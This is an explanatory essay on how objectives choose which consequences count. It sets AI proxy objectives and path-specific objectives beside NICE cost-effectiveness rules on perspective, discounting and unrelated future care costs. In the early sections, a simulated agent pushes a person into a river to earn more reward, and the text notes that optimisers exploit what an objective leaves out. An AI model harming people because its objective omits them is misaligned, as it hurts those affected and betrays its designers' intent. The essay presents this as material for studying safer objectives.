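# Choosing Which Consequences an AI Objective Counts

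## How an objective counts consequences

An objective is a rule that scores options so that a person or a machine can pick the best one. Every choice has more consequences than a rule can list, so whoever writes the rule also decides, openly or by default, which consequences affect the score. That decision is the objective's accounting boundary, and two different boundaries can rank the same options in opposite orders. Health economists draw a boundary when they judge whether a treatment is worth its price, and engineers draw one when they write the scoring rule from which an AI system learns.

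The Swedish county council of Västerbotten was spending 36.5 million kronor (SEK) on drugs and stop-smoking advice to prevent heart attacks and strokes. In *Does productivity influence priority setting?*, Lindholm, Löfroth and Rosén (2008) calculated who would get treatment if the money went first to the groups where a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), one year of life weighted by its health quality, cost least. Two of the groups were men in their fifties and women in their sixties, all non-smokers in the same bands of cholesterol and blood pressure. If only the health sector's own costs count, a QALY costs SEK 94,239 among the men and SEK 72,841 among the women, so the women come first. Also counting patients' own expenses and the earnings saved by preventing illness lowers the cost to SEK 42,002 for the men but only to SEK 68,690 for the women, which puts the men first.

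Both rankings cover the same drugs and patients, but the wider account favours men in their fifties because they have more years of wages ahead of them, and higher wages, than women close to retirement. With a fixed budget, some patients go without treatment under either ranking. The groups treated only under the health-sector account, all women in their sixties, would gain about 730 more QALYs than the groups they displace. Treating the groups that qualify only under the wider account, mostly younger men, would instead lower the net cost to society by SEK 93 million. Still, Lindholm and colleagues found that about 90% of groups kept their place under both accounts. At least for a fixed list of options, the choice of which consequences to count made little difference except near the budget line.

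### A sum with switches

Let *a* stand for an option, such as a treatment or a plan, and let e₁(a), e₂(a) and so on stand for its effects. An effect here is the difference between what happens if one chooses *a* and what would have happened otherwise, which is called the baseline. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (Korf, Hunink and colleagues, 2026) treats health evaluations this way, as a contrast between the costs and health of the same people under two different treatments.

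Each effect gets a weight w, which says how good or bad one unit of it is. Each also gets a switch s, which is 1 if the boundary lets the effect in and 0 if it does not. The score of an option is then

V(a) = s₁w₁e₁(a) + s₂w₂e₂(a) + … + sₙwₙeₙ(a)

and the accounting boundary is the row of switches s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. A weight of zero would do the same to the arithmetic as a switch at zero. Keeping them apart makes it possible to write down a common situation, in which the designers do care about something (w is not zero) and their objective leaves it out anyway (s = 0).

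*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, so every weight is 1. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective, so the switches are 1, 1, 0, 0. The result is a proxy objective, which is an objective that the system optimises but that differs from what its designers care about.

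The notation also shows when an omission changes a decision. Reversing every switch makes the sum equal the hidden part of an option's value, which the objective leaves out. Including that part reverses the ranking of two options if the hidden difference between them is larger than the visible difference and favors the other option.

### Unpredicted, unweighted, forbidden to cause, forbidden as a reason

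An effect can fail to influence a choice in several ways, which people often confuse. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a small simulated world that helps distinguish them. An agent earns a reward for reaching some ice cream, and a larger one for taking the short path and arriving while the ice cream is still cold. A person is standing on that path beside a river. The agent can knock the person into the water or take the longer path.

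The agent may not predict the splash, and so estimate the effect as zero when it isn't. The objective might still count that effect, in which case a better model of the world would fix the problem.

In other cases, the agent predicts the splash accurately, but the objective gives it no weight (s = 0). Better prediction does not help then, and may make matters worse. Under an ordinary objective, the best strategy in the simulation is to push the person off the path and then walk down it.

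A designer can instead forbid the agent to cause the effect. Barging is then ruled out before the agent's options are scored, however much reward it would bring. The ban can cover an outcome (nobody ends up in the river because of the agent) or an act (no pushing). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a related distinction between consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome, and deontological ones, which judge the agent's actions directly. Their example of a deontological objective is training a system to imitate what humans do.

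The last option is to forbid the agent to use the effect as a reason for acting. A path-specific objective does this by counting an action's effects only when they travel along chosen causal paths. In the simulation, the agent is scored on a version of the world in which the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Barging gains nothing there, so the agent goes the long way. It can still respond to where the person actually is, and may use the short path if it happens to be clear. The objective removes the motive for knocking the person into the water, but it doesn't rule out accidents. A version of the agent that sometimes acts at random still occasionally knocks the person in.

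### The terms of cost-effectiveness analysis

Most of the health terms here follow the manual of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2022). NICE committees judge which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for. NICE last updated the manual in March 2026.

The quality weight in a QALY is 1 for full health, 0 for a state as bad as death, and below 0 for states people rate as worse than death. Four years at a weight of 0.5 make two QALYs. NICE bases the weights on the preferences of a sample of the British public and applies them to patients' own reports of their health.

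The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings, compared with the alternative. A drug that costs £30,000 more than the existing one and brings 1.5 more QALYs has a ratio of £20,000 per QALY.

The threshold is the highest cost per QALY a health system will normally accept. It is needed because the budget is fixed, so money for a new drug comes out of other patients' care. NICE raised its standard range to £25,000–£35,000 in April 2026 on the government's direction (NICE, 2026), so the drug above would pass comfortably. The committee doesn't apply the range mechanically. Above £25,000, it looks harder at how certain the estimate is and at benefits the QALY doesn't capture.

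Economists use "perspective" to mean whose costs and benefits an analysis counts, such as those of the health service, the state budget or society. A patient's bus fare to the clinic counts from the perspective of society but not from that of the NHS. Sittimart, Rattanavipapong and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of the perspectives used in health economic evaluations*, point out that perspective also determines how to treat a transfer, which is money that moves from one party to another without using up resources. Sickness benefit is a cost to the ministry that pays it and a gain to the patient who receives it, so the two typically cancel out for society as a whole.

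NICE counts health effects on patients and, where relevant, on carers, but the only costs it counts are those of the NHS and publicly funded social care. The standard analysis therefore excludes lost production, although analysts can estimate it and may show it to the committee separately. It also excludes the costs of unrelated illnesses in the years of life that a treatment adds, a rule that economists have disputed for decades. Under NICE's manual, a committee may consider a treatment's effect on health inequality, but may not use it as a reason to restrict the treatment to a subgroup defined by social characteristics alone.

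In two reviews of economic evaluations, switching from the health payer's perspective to society's left most conclusions unchanged, much as most of the Swedish groups kept their place. *How relevant are social costs in economic evaluations?* covers 55 evaluations in Alzheimer's disease. The switch turned ten treatments from a net cost into a net saving, and two from a net saving into a net cost. *Does the inclusion of societal costs change the economic evaluations recommendations?*, a similar review for multiple sclerosis, found that the wider perspective changed the conclusions of ten evaluations, almost 15% of the total.

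Discounting gives costs and benefits less weight the further in the future they occur. NICE's standard rate is 3.5% a year for both costs and health, so a QALY gained in 20 years counts as about half a QALY today. For some treatments that restore people to near-full health for a very long time, the committee may consider a rate of 1.5%, at which the same QALY counts as 0.74.

Comparing a ratio with a threshold amounts to calculating a sum like V(a). *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* points out that the comparison is mathematically equivalent to calculating net health benefit, which is the QALYs gained, minus the extra cost divided by the threshold. Dividing by the threshold converts the extra cost into the QALYs that the money could have bought elsewhere. Here are the two Swedish groups in that form, at an illustrative threshold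 of SEK 75,000.

| In QALYs, rounded | Men in their fifties | Women in their sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Health gained | 624 | 1,541 |
| Net cost to the health sector | −784 | −1,497 |
| Score with earnings and patients' expenses switched out | −160 | +44 |
| Earnings saved, less patients' expenses | +435 | +85 |
| Score with them switched in | +275 | +130 |

One switch moves the men from a clear rejection to first place.

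### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule scores its actions or their results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The examples here use a cleaning robot.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The rule that scores what a learning agent does or brings about | One point for each square metre of floor cleaned |
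| Policy | The agent's way of choosing an action in each situation (nothing to do with government) | Head for the charger when the battery falls below 20% |
| Episode | One run of the task, from a starting state to an end | From leaving the charger to docking again |
| Return | The sum of rewards, often discounted, that the agent is trained to maximise | 40 square metres cleaned in one run, undiscounted: 40 points |
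| Horizon | The point in time after which effects are no longer counted | With a limit of 200 steps, a battery ruined at step 201 costs nothing |

With discounting, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward at the next step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, three rewards of one point each add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. The return is V(a) spread out over time. Discounting reduces the weights of later effects, while a horizon sets the switches of effects beyond it to 0. An effect that the reward function does not include, such as a scratch on the floor, has its switch at 0 from the start.

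The reasons for discounting are partly technical. If a task has no end, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a discount factor γ below 1 gives strong guarantees that standard algorithms will converge on an answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a more natural interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance that everything stops at the next step. Neither means that later effects matter less in themselves.

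A rule of thumb in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the effective horizon at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The weight on rewards declines gradually, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 0.37 of an immediate one, and the figure falls below 0.01 only at around 500 steps. By the same rule, NICE's discount rate of 3.5% a year, a discount factor of about 0.966, gives an effective horizon of roughly 30 years.

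Designers can omit discounting if they fix the number of steps. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid favouring short-term rewards. However, the objective then ignores everything that happens after the last step.

### Why compare AI objectives with health economics

Many institutions leave some consequences out of their decisions, but few write down which ones. Health economics has explicit formulas, and NICE publishes its inclusions and exclusions paragraph by paragraph, so an outsider can change one of them and recompute the result. These choices also affect real decisions, since the NHS normally has three months to comply when NICE recommends that it fund a treatment. NICE was also able to estimate in advance that its new threshold would lead to three to five more approvals a year.

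The comparison is limited because an optimiser considers far more options than a NICE committee does. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year, and each committee compares a treatment with a short list of alternatives that people have already thought of. If the formula misses something important, someone at the meeting can point it out, and the rules let the committee act on it. An optimiser searches a space of strategies that Marklund and colleagues describe as vast, and the better it searches, the more likely it is to find an option that scores well because of what the objective leaves out.

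## Should a treatment be charged for the later illnesses of the people it saves?

Someone who survives a heart attack at 60 may live another 20 years, and those years cost money. *Reconsidering the Scope of Cost-Effectiveness Analyses in Healthcare* (de Vries, 2024) divides these costs by cause into three kinds. Future related costs are the costs of treating the same condition, such as regular visits to a cardiologist. Future unrelated costs, which NICE leaves out, are the costs of treating other conditions during the added years, such as a broken leg. Future non-medical costs are what the survivor consumes outside the health system, such as food and housing, minus what he or she produces by working.

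Hardly anyone objects to counting the costs of related care, such as a heart patient's visits to a cardiologist. *Consensus-based cross-European recommendations for the identification, measurement and valuation of costs* reports that experts agreed unanimously to include related costs but split almost evenly over unrelated ones, with 53% in favor of including them in the first round of voting and 50% in the second. Opponents said that the calculations need too many assumptions. The steering committee still recommended including unrelated costs when a treatment extends life, because the later care uses up real resources.

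### Two treatments at the same price

Suppose treatment A costs £20,000 and adds two years of life at a quality of 0.8. Treatment B costs the same and adds no time, but it improves the years the patient already has by 1.5 QALYs. Patients who live longer because of A use £4,000 of care a year for other illnesses. Without discounting, the two compare as follows.

| | A: longer life | B: better life |
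|---|---|---|
| Cost of the treatment | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Years of life added | 2 | 0 |
| QALYs gained | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Cost per QALY, unrelated care switched out | £12,500 | £13,333 |
| Unrelated care in the added years | £8,000 | £0 |
| Cost per QALY, unrelated care switched in | £17,500 | £13,333 |

Both treatments would pass NICE's threshold either way. The order matters if the budget stretches to only one of them.

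The charge adds £5,000 to A's ratio because each QALY from A takes 1.25 years of living, and each of those years costs £4,000. In general the addition is

c × ΔL / ΔQ

where c is the yearly cost of unrelated care, ΔL the number of life-years gained and ΔQ the number of QALYs gained. For B, ΔL is zero and so is the addition, however much other care its patients need. Any c above £667 is enough to put B first.

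Adding more years at the same quality raises ΔL and ΔQ in proportion, so a treatment that adds ten years has the same £5,000 added to its cost per QALY as one that adds two. This amount is larger when the care is expensive or the survivors are in poor health. It would double if their quality of life were 0.4 instead of 0.8.

Non-medical costs can change the result much more. Suppose A's patients each consume £15,000 a year in food, housing and everything else. If they are retired, also counting this consumption raises A's ratio from £17,500 to £36,250. If they work and produce £20,000 a year, counting both consumption and production lowers the ratio to £11,250. The Swedish men in their fifties overtook the older women for a similar reason.

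### What the economic models assume

Garber (1999), in *Advances in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Health Interventions*, traces the disagreement to recommendations from 1977, which favoured always counting unrelated costs, and from 1986, which favoured leaving them out. Economists then tried to settle it by modelling what a rational person would want a perfect insurer to pay for.

Garber and Charles Phelps published one such model in 1997. In a simplified form, a person decides how much to spend today on treatment that improves the odds of being alive later:

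Expected utility = U₀(Y₀ − x) + F₁U₁(Y₁) + F₂U₂(Y₂) + …

Here x is spending on treatment, Y₀ is income in the present period, Y₁ is income in the next one, and F₁ is the probability of living to receive it. Each U is the well-being that the person gets from a period, given income and health. The person should keep buying treatment until one more QALY costs

υ / U₀′

which is the well-being from a period of life divided by the well-being from one more pound today. That ratio is the threshold.

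The rule leaves out unrelated care because the model fixes each period's income in advance. A survivor's later care comes out of the survivor's later income, so it uses no one's current income. Garber shows that if analysts add the cost of that care to the ratio, the right threshold becomes υ/U₀′ plus a constant. He and Phelps concluded that analysts could include or exclude unrelated costs, provided they adjusted the threshold to match.

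The adjustment fails for treatments A and B because the constant would have to be £5,000 for A and zero for B, and a health system has only one threshold for both. It works among treatments that add years of similar quality and similar cost. It can't correct a comparison between longer life and better life, which is what the dispute is about.

The model also depends on a strict meaning of "unrelated". Among people who reach a given age, spending on other care at that age must be the same whether or not they had the treatment. Garber's example is a young accident victim who loses a lot of blood but, after recovering, has the same future health as anyone else. Many treatments don't meet this condition. In *Future costs and the future of cost-effectiveness analysis* (2008), Garber and Phelps mention people treated for cancer in early adulthood, who have a higher risk of a second cancer later.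 They accept that the assumption is untenable for preventive care, which is meant to change future spending on illness.

David Meltzer reached the opposite conclusion in the same journal that year. In *Accounting for Future Costs in Medical Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (1997), he argued that the analysis matches the choices people would make over a whole lifetime only if it counts all future medical and non-medical spending. Garber explains that Meltzer let people borrow and lend, and separated spending on health from other consumption. Income is no longer tied to a fixed period, so the money for an extra year of life has to come from elsewhere in the lifetime budget. Meltzer's ratio therefore adds a future cost to the current cost. He also found that the usual methods overstate the cost-effectiveness of life-extending treatments for older people relative to treatments that improve quality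 of life.

### Why the survival probability decides the result

Lee (2008), in *Future costs in cost effectiveness analysis*, reproduced Meltzer's result and traced it to the budget constraint, the equation that limits what people can spend. Meltzer had written the constraint as an annuity, which pays its members for as long as they live and uses the money left by those who die early to support those who live longer. Lee objected to this formulation and, using a more general version of Garber and Phelps's model, concluded that counting unrelated costs distorts decisions.

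A two-period model is enough to show what is at stake. A person earns y₀ and consumes c₀ now, and earns y₁ in the next period if still alive. Spending x on treatment raises the probability F of surviving, and P is the treatment cost of one additional survivor. A survivor spends m on unrelated medical care and g on everything else. The monetary value of surviving is V/U′.

If each period has to pay for itself, the constraints are

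c₀ + x = y₀ and g + m = y₁

and F appears in neither. Raising F costs only the treatment, so the best amount of treatment is the one at which

P = V/U′

and m has dropped out. If everyone shares one pool of money across both periods, the constraint is

c₀ + x + F(g + m) = y₀ + F·y₁

An additional survivor now costs the treatment plus whatever he or she consumes beyond what he or she earns:

P + m + g − y₁ = V/U′

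This is a simple version of Meltzer's result. If survivors earn exactly what they spend, the last three terms on the left cancel, and the rule reduces to the one without future costs. Garber and Phelps's conclusion relies on that special case. That case poorly describes retired people, who typically use the most health care and earn the least.

Suppose a treatment keeps 50 more people alive out of 1,000, and each of those 50 needs £4,000 of other care. If each period pays for itself, every survivor has the income to cover the £4,000. If care is funded from a shared pool, someone has to find the extra £200,000. A model that leaves F out of the constraint assumes nobody has to find that money, so it can't be used to test whether the cost matters.

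In *Future costs in economic evaluation*, Feenstra, van Baal and colleagues (2008) called Lee's budget constraint unrealistic and uncommon. They argued that his own model, applied to evaluations as economists actually carry them out, implies that unrelated medical costs should count. Lee's constraint may suit someone who lives on private savings, has no insurance and has to save for old age whether or not they reach it. Better odds of survival don't change how much that person has to save. But almost all the organizations that use cost-effectiveness analysis are insurers or public health services, which run on pooled money.

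Garber and Phelps, commenting on the exchange, said practitioners would welcome Lee's conclusion because it would spare them some difficult estimates. They also pointed out that their own model, like Meltzer's and Lee's, assumes that people choose future medical care optimally. Where a government subsidises that care, people may use more of it than they would buy with their own money.

### A fixed health budget

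All of these models start from a person's well-being over a lifetime, but a health service could argue that its job is narrower. In *Future costs, fixed healthcare budgets and the decision rules of cost-effectiveness analysis* (2014), Pieter van Baal, Meltzer and Werner Brouwer considered a decision maker who wants the most health from a fixed health care budget. They concluded that even this decision maker should count both related and unrelated medical costs.

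Perry-Duxbury, Asaria and colleagues (2020), in *Cured Today, Ill Tomorrow*, write the rule for such a budget in a form that shows why. Let L be length of life, Q its quality, Cᵣ and Cᵤ the yearly costs of related and unrelated care, and k the threshold. A treatment is worth funding if

[Δ(L × Cᵣ) + ΔL × Cᵤ] / Δ(L × Q) < k

The treatment changes how many years patients need unrelated care, but not the yearly cost of that care, Cᵤ, so the second term multiplies Cᵤ by ΔL. Leaving that term out means treating a survivor's hip replacement as if it cost the service nothing, when the same money could have paid for somebody else's.

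This argument assumes much less than Meltzer's. It requires only that the budget is fixed and that the service will go on treating the people it saves, and it makes no claim about how people value consumption or save money. It also counts only costs to the health budget. A survivor's food and rent cost the NHS nothing, so they count only for a decision maker who takes society's perspective.

### Matching costs to benefits

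The economist John Nyman proposed a consistency test that doesn't require a model of the budget. *The relevance of future, unrelated health costs in economic evaluation* (Kearns, 2020), a report for NICE, describes the test as including a cost in the ratio if it pays for resources that directly produce the benefit being counted. The cost of unrelated medical care passes this test. Suppose a vaccine saves a child from a fatal infection, and the analyst credits it with 80 more years of life. That figure comes from life expectancy tables, and people live that long partly because doctors treat their appendicitis, asthma and eventually cancer. Because the analyst has counted the benefit of that care, the analyst should also count its cost.

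Food and housing are harder to judge under the same rule. They help keep people alive, but a QALY measures health, so it probably misses most of what people get from a comfortable home or a good meal. De Vries identifies this as an important argument against including non-medical consumption, since counting its cost without its benefits would also be inconsistent. In practice, analysts who take society's perspective generally count what survivors produce but leave out what they consume.

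*Unrelated Future Costs and Unrelated Future Benefits* (Morton, Adler and colleagues, 2016) sets out the possible ways to handle unrelated medical care in a two-by-two table, shown below with an assessment of each combination.

| | Health benefits of unrelated care counted | Health benefits of unrelated care left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs of unrelated care counted** | Consistent, and describes what will happen | Inconsistent, and biased against longer life |
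| **Costs of unrelated care left out** | Inconsistent, and biased towards longer life; the usual practice | Consistent, but describes a world without other care |

The usual practice of leaving out the cost of later care favours life extension because only treatments that add years get credit for the health that other care produces in those years. Treatment A is credited with two years at a quality of 0.8, which its patients reach with the help of £8,000 of other care. Treatment B's patients would have lived those years and used that care anyway, so leaving out its cost doesn't favour B.

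Analysts could restore consistency by leaving out both the costs and the benefits. They would then have to estimate how long and how well A's patients would live if nobody treated their other illnesses. Morton and colleagues consider this impossible in many settings. Countries where few people have access to medical care provide examples of untreated disease, but their data are poor, and their people also face infections, bad sanitation and conflict. Kidney failure is an exception, because life expectancy without dialysis is close to zero.

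Even a perfect estimate would be of little use to the decision-maker. Suppose A's patients would gain only 1.0 QALY without other care. A costs £20,000 per QALY if the costs and benefits of other care are left out, and £17,500 if both are counted. A health service with a threshold of £18,000 that left them out would reject A because of a situation its patients will never be in. Economists would call its analysis internally consistent, because the costs match the benefits, but not externally consistent, because it doesn't cover what the decision will really lead to.

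Kearns doubts that NICE appraisals count unrelated benefits as regularly as this argument supposes. Only 6 of 71 submissions to NICE between 2005 and 2008 adjusted quality of life for age, and 24 of 214 British assessments published between 2004 and 2010 used data from outside the clinical trial. These figures weaken the point about life tables, but survival figures taken directly from a trial already include some of the unrelated benefits, because patients in trials also see doctors about their other illnesses.

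Analysts who count only related costs also have to decide which costs are related, a decision they could avoid by counting all medical costs. One reviewer of Morton and colleagues' article asked whether anyone knows enough about rheumatoid arthritis to say which cancers or heart diseases are unrelated to it.

### How much the ratio rises

Perry-Duxbury and colleagues set out to show that the estimates are feasible in England and Wales. Their method doesn't predict which diseases a survivor will get. It takes the average NHS spending on a person of each age and multiplies it by the extra chance of being alive at that age:

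Extra unrelated cost = sum over all ages a of [l′(a) − l(a)] × u(a)

Here l′(a) is the probability that a treated patient is alive at age a, l(a) is the same probability under the alternative treatment, and u(a) is average yearly spending on unrelated diseases. The spending figures cover hospital care, GPs and medicines in 2011, broken down by age and sex. The survival curves come from published evaluations of each treatment.

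The averages need two corrections. They include the disease under study, so Perry-Duxbury and colleagues subtract its share of average spending to avoid counting it twice. They also contain the high cost of the last year of life, which a life-saving treatment postpones. Everyone dies once, treated or not, so a method that ignores this overstates the extra cost. To separate the two, let m be the share of people who die at a given age and v the number of times more that a dying person costs than a survivor. A survivor then costs

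average cost / [1 + (v − 1) × m]

If the average cost is £3,000 per person, 5% of people die and v is 10, the cost is about £2,070 for a survivor and £20,700 for a person in the last year of life.

They applied the method to two cancer drugs and to a procedure that replaces a heart valve without open surgery. The table shows their results with both corrections, at 2018 prices and NICE's discount rate.

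| Treatment and starting age | Life-years gained | QALYs gained | Published cost per QALY | With unrelated care | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osimertinib for lung cancer, 62 | 3.12 | 1.54 | £42,956 | £47,225 | 10% |
| Midostaurin for leukaemia, 48 | 1.67 | 1.47 | £38,033 | £40,594 | 7% |
| Heart valve replacement, 80 | 1.80 | 1.24 | £16,905 | £22,308 | 32% |

The abstract gives the rise as 7% to 13%. That range fits the two cancer drugs, whose increases depend on which corrections are applied. The ratio for the heart valve rises by 32% to 46%, partly because its patients are 80, and a year of ordinary care costs much more at that age than at 48. The percentage is also high because the procedure was cheap for its benefits to begin with. In pounds, its increase of about £5,400 per QALY isn't far above osimertinib's £4,300. Osimertinib adds two life-years for every QALY, so each QALY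 includes the cost of two years of other care.

Many of the heart patients also have diabetes, and including its cost raises their ratio to about £23,500, which is above £20,000, the bottom of the range NICE used at the time. The procedure is still the best value of the three by a wide margin, and the order of the other two doesn't change. NICE recommended all three, including the cancer drugs, whose published ratios were already above £30,000. The measured effect is big enough to matter for a treatment near the threshold, but these cases don't show that it would have changed a decision.

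The estimates are probably low. They leave out long-term care, which is a large expense for the very old, and they assume that survivors cost the same as other people of their age, although Kearns notes that strokes are three to five times as common among people with cancer in the UK as in the general population. The increase of a third for patients in their eighties is evidence against Garber and Phelps's 2008 speculation that leaving out unrelated costs would make little difference.

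Perry-Duxbury and colleagues also calculated the cost per QALY when saving a life is itself free, for instance by preventing a car accident. Later medical care comes to about £1,300 per QALY for a newborn and £8,000 for someone aged 80. A child's expensive years are far off, so discounting shrinks their cost, and the many cheap years in between add a lot of health. Counting unrelated care therefore does little to weaken the case for treating children. Morton and colleagues expect it to most disadvantage treatments for older people with several illnesses, and treatments for diseases such as pancreatic cancer, which otherwise kill quickly and at little medical cost.

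A health service that counts these costs for new treatments should also count them in its threshold, since some of the care that a new treatment displaces keeps people alive too. If the threshold and the treatments' ratios rose by the same amount, Garber and Phelps would be right that the choice of method makes no difference. Perry-Duxbury, Lomas and colleagues (2022), in *The Relevance of Including Future Healthcare Costs in Cost-Effectiveness Threshold Calculations*, recalculated an estimate of what the NHS pays for an additional QALY. Including future costs raised it by £743, from £12,936 to £13,679, whereas the ratios of the three treatments had each risen by several thousand pounds. The threshold rises less because extra NHS spending mostly improves people's quality of life, for example in respiratory and mental illness, and adds relatively few years. Adjusting the threshold therefore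 offsets only a small part of the charge on life-extending treatments.

### Is later care a separate decision?

Some economists accept these figures but still reject the charge. They argue that a heart attack treatment should be judged on its own merits, because paying for it today does not commit anyone to paying for the patient's dementia care decades from now. The health service will decide then whether dementia care is worth its price, and it may have treatments that nobody has invented yet.

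Morton and colleagues describe this as a narrow view of what is being decided, and contrast it with a broad view. Their example is a woman of 30 whose life doctors save in 2015 and who may need care for dementia in 2065. No one knows what that care will cost or consist of. On the broad view, analysts assume she will receive roughly what an 80-year-old receives today, because refusing her care may be politically or ethically impossible.

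The broad view is more convincing, partly because the argument for the narrow view would also exclude costs that its supporters count. Nobody has made a binding commitment to the survivor's cardiologist visits either, yet supporters of the narrow view include those. They also usually count the years of life that later care makes possible, although by their own reasoning those years belong to a future decision. The woman's dementia care in 2065 can happen only if doctors save her now, so it is an effect of saving her, even though it is harder to predict because somebody else will approve it.

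Uncertainty about distant costs also matters less than it seems, because discounting shrinks them. At NICE's discount rate, £10,000 of care in 50 years counts as about £1,800 today, and Garber observes that different methods of estimating very distant costs therefore often give similar present values. Where the uncertainty is serious, Morton and colleagues suggest calculating several scenarios. Leaving the cost out is the same as assuming that later care is free.

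The strength of this commitment varies between countries. Perry-Duxbury and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may apply less in low- and middle-income countries, where the range of care the health system promises is less stable. An analyst there might reasonably assume that survivors will get less treatment, but would then also have to assume that they will live shorter or less healthy lives.

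The narrow view is strongest when later care is poor value. In the example, other care supplied 0.6 of treatment A's 1.6 QALYs for £8,000, or £13,333 per QALY, while A without that care cost £20,000 per QALY. The combined figure, here £17,500, always lies between the two, so if both parts meet a threshold, the whole does too. Counting the costs and benefits of later care can therefore make a worthwhile treatment fail only if the health service already pays for later care that fails its own test, as it does with dialysis.

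## Treatments that fail the test even when they are free

Dialysis filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Suppose it costs the NHS £30,000 a year per patient, and a new drug gives a dialysis patient one more year of life at a quality of 0.6. Even if the maker supplies the drug free, the extra year costs £30,000 in dialysis and brings 0.6 QALYs, which is £50,000 per QALY. A committee that counted the cost of dialysis and strictly applied NICE's range of £25,000–£35,000 would refuse a free drug that keeps people alive. To bring the ratio down to £35,000, the maker would have to pay the NHS £9,000 per patient.

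Davis (2014), in *Assessing technologies that are not cost-effective at a zero price*, a report for NICE, gives the general condition. If a drug's only benefit is longer life, it fails at any price when

k × q < c

where k is the threshold, q the quality of life in the added time, and c the yearly cost of care during that time. With k at £35,000 and q at 0.6, the drug fails if the care costs more than £21,000 a year. How well the drug works makes no difference to the result. A drug that added five years would have the same ratio of £50,000, and its maker would have to pay £45,000 per patient, ignoring discounting.

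### Cancer drugs that prolong expensive care

NICE commissioned the report because of pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug that patients take together with two older ones, trastuzumab and docetaxel. In the main trial, the median time before the cancer progressed was 18.5 months with pertuzumab and 12.4 months without it. Patients stay on trastuzumab during that time, so a longer delay increases spending on trastuzumab. The manufacturer told NICE that, on plausible assumptions, pertuzumab would not be cost-effective at any price.

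The table applies the condition to three NICE appraisals, using costs and quality weights that Davis took from them. The last column is the yearly cost of care divided by the quality weight, which is what a QALY would cost if a free drug only prolonged that stage of illness.

| Stage of illness (drug under appraisal) | Care per year | Quality weight | Cost per QALY with a free drug |
|---|---|---|---|
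| Kidney failure, on dialysis (cinacalcet) | £15,643 | 0.67 | £23,200 |
| Breast cancer before it progresses (pertuzumab) | £27,253 | 0.785 | £34,700 |
| Urinary tract cancer before it progresses (vinflunine) | £7,020 | 0.65 | £10,800 |
| Urinary tract cancer after it progresses (vinflunine) | £16,080 | 0.25 | £64,300 |

NICE's upper limit was £30,000 at the time, so patients on pertuzumab would have needed a quality of life above 0.90 for the extra months to be worth their cost. The highest value in the manufacturer's model was 0.785. With today's upper limit of £35,000 and the old costs, the extra months would just pass, leaving about £220 a year to pay for pertuzumab.

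Even if vinflunine were free, treatment with it would cost £27,478 per QALY. About 41% of the life it added came after the cancer had progressed, when patients had stopped taking it and needed £1,340 of care a month. Those months raised its cost per QALY, so a drug that delayed progression equally well but whose patients died sooner afterwards would have scored better.

Before accepting a result like that, a committee should check whether the analysis omits any benefits. Davis points out that standard quality-of-life questionnaires may not measure what matters to people near death. Palliative care after progression made up 14% of vinflunine's extra cost, but the manufacturer's analysis left out any relief that care brought to the patients' families.

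The cost of administering a free drug, like the cost of background care, can make it fail the test. Cetuximab, for head and neck cancer, had a ratio of £37,403 at a price of zero, and 95% of the remaining cost was for administering drugs, mostly cetuximab itself. Those costs should be counted on almost any view, because the NHS would not incur them without the drug.

The problem may be getting more common. *The impact of inflation on incremental costs in HTA* (Large, 2026) modelled hypothetical cancer drugs based on three recent NICE appraisals. Rising NHS costs alone made their cost-effectiveness ratios about 30% to 45% higher for a launch in 2030 than for one in 2000. For comparison, the 2026 change raised the bottom of NICE's threshold range by 25% and the top by 17%. The drug industry founded the paper's publisher, the Office of Health Economics, which has an interest in the result.

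### Is it fair to charge patients for their dialysis?

In a published exchange that Davis describes, Grima and colleagues argued that dialysis is an unrelated cost if a drug changes only how long patients live, not how much dialysis they need while alive. They said the health service has already decided to pay for dialysis, so it should not deny these patients other treatments because dialysis is expensive. Their argument covers statins as well as drugs for the complications of kidney failure. The argument is appealing because, in the opening example, a course of antibiotics that saved a dialysis patient from pneumonia would also fail the test.

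Pieter van Baal and colleagues replied that the extra dialysis uses money that could do more good for other patients. The NHS pays about £13,000 for an additional QALY, so the £30,000 for another year of dialysis could instead bring other patients about 2.3 QALYs, compared with 0.6 for the dialysis patient. Van Baal and colleagues would count the whole cost and deal with fairness separately.

In *Changes to NICE regulations*, the Department of Health and Social Care argued that ministers should set the threshold so that it could also reflect industrial policy, economic growth and investment. Those may be good reasons to pay more for new drugs, but raising the threshold does not change how much other care is displaced by spending £30,000 on dialysis.

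In 2014, NICE's policy on social value judgements prevented committees from treating dialysis patients differently solely because of their background costs. For example, a committee could not exclude them from a statin recommendation for that reason alone. But the policy gave no such protection when everyone eligible for a drug was on dialysis. A dialysis patient could therefore get one life-extending drug because most of its users had healthy kidneys, but be refused an equally effective drug that only dialysis patients were eligible for.

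### How NICE decided on cinacalcet

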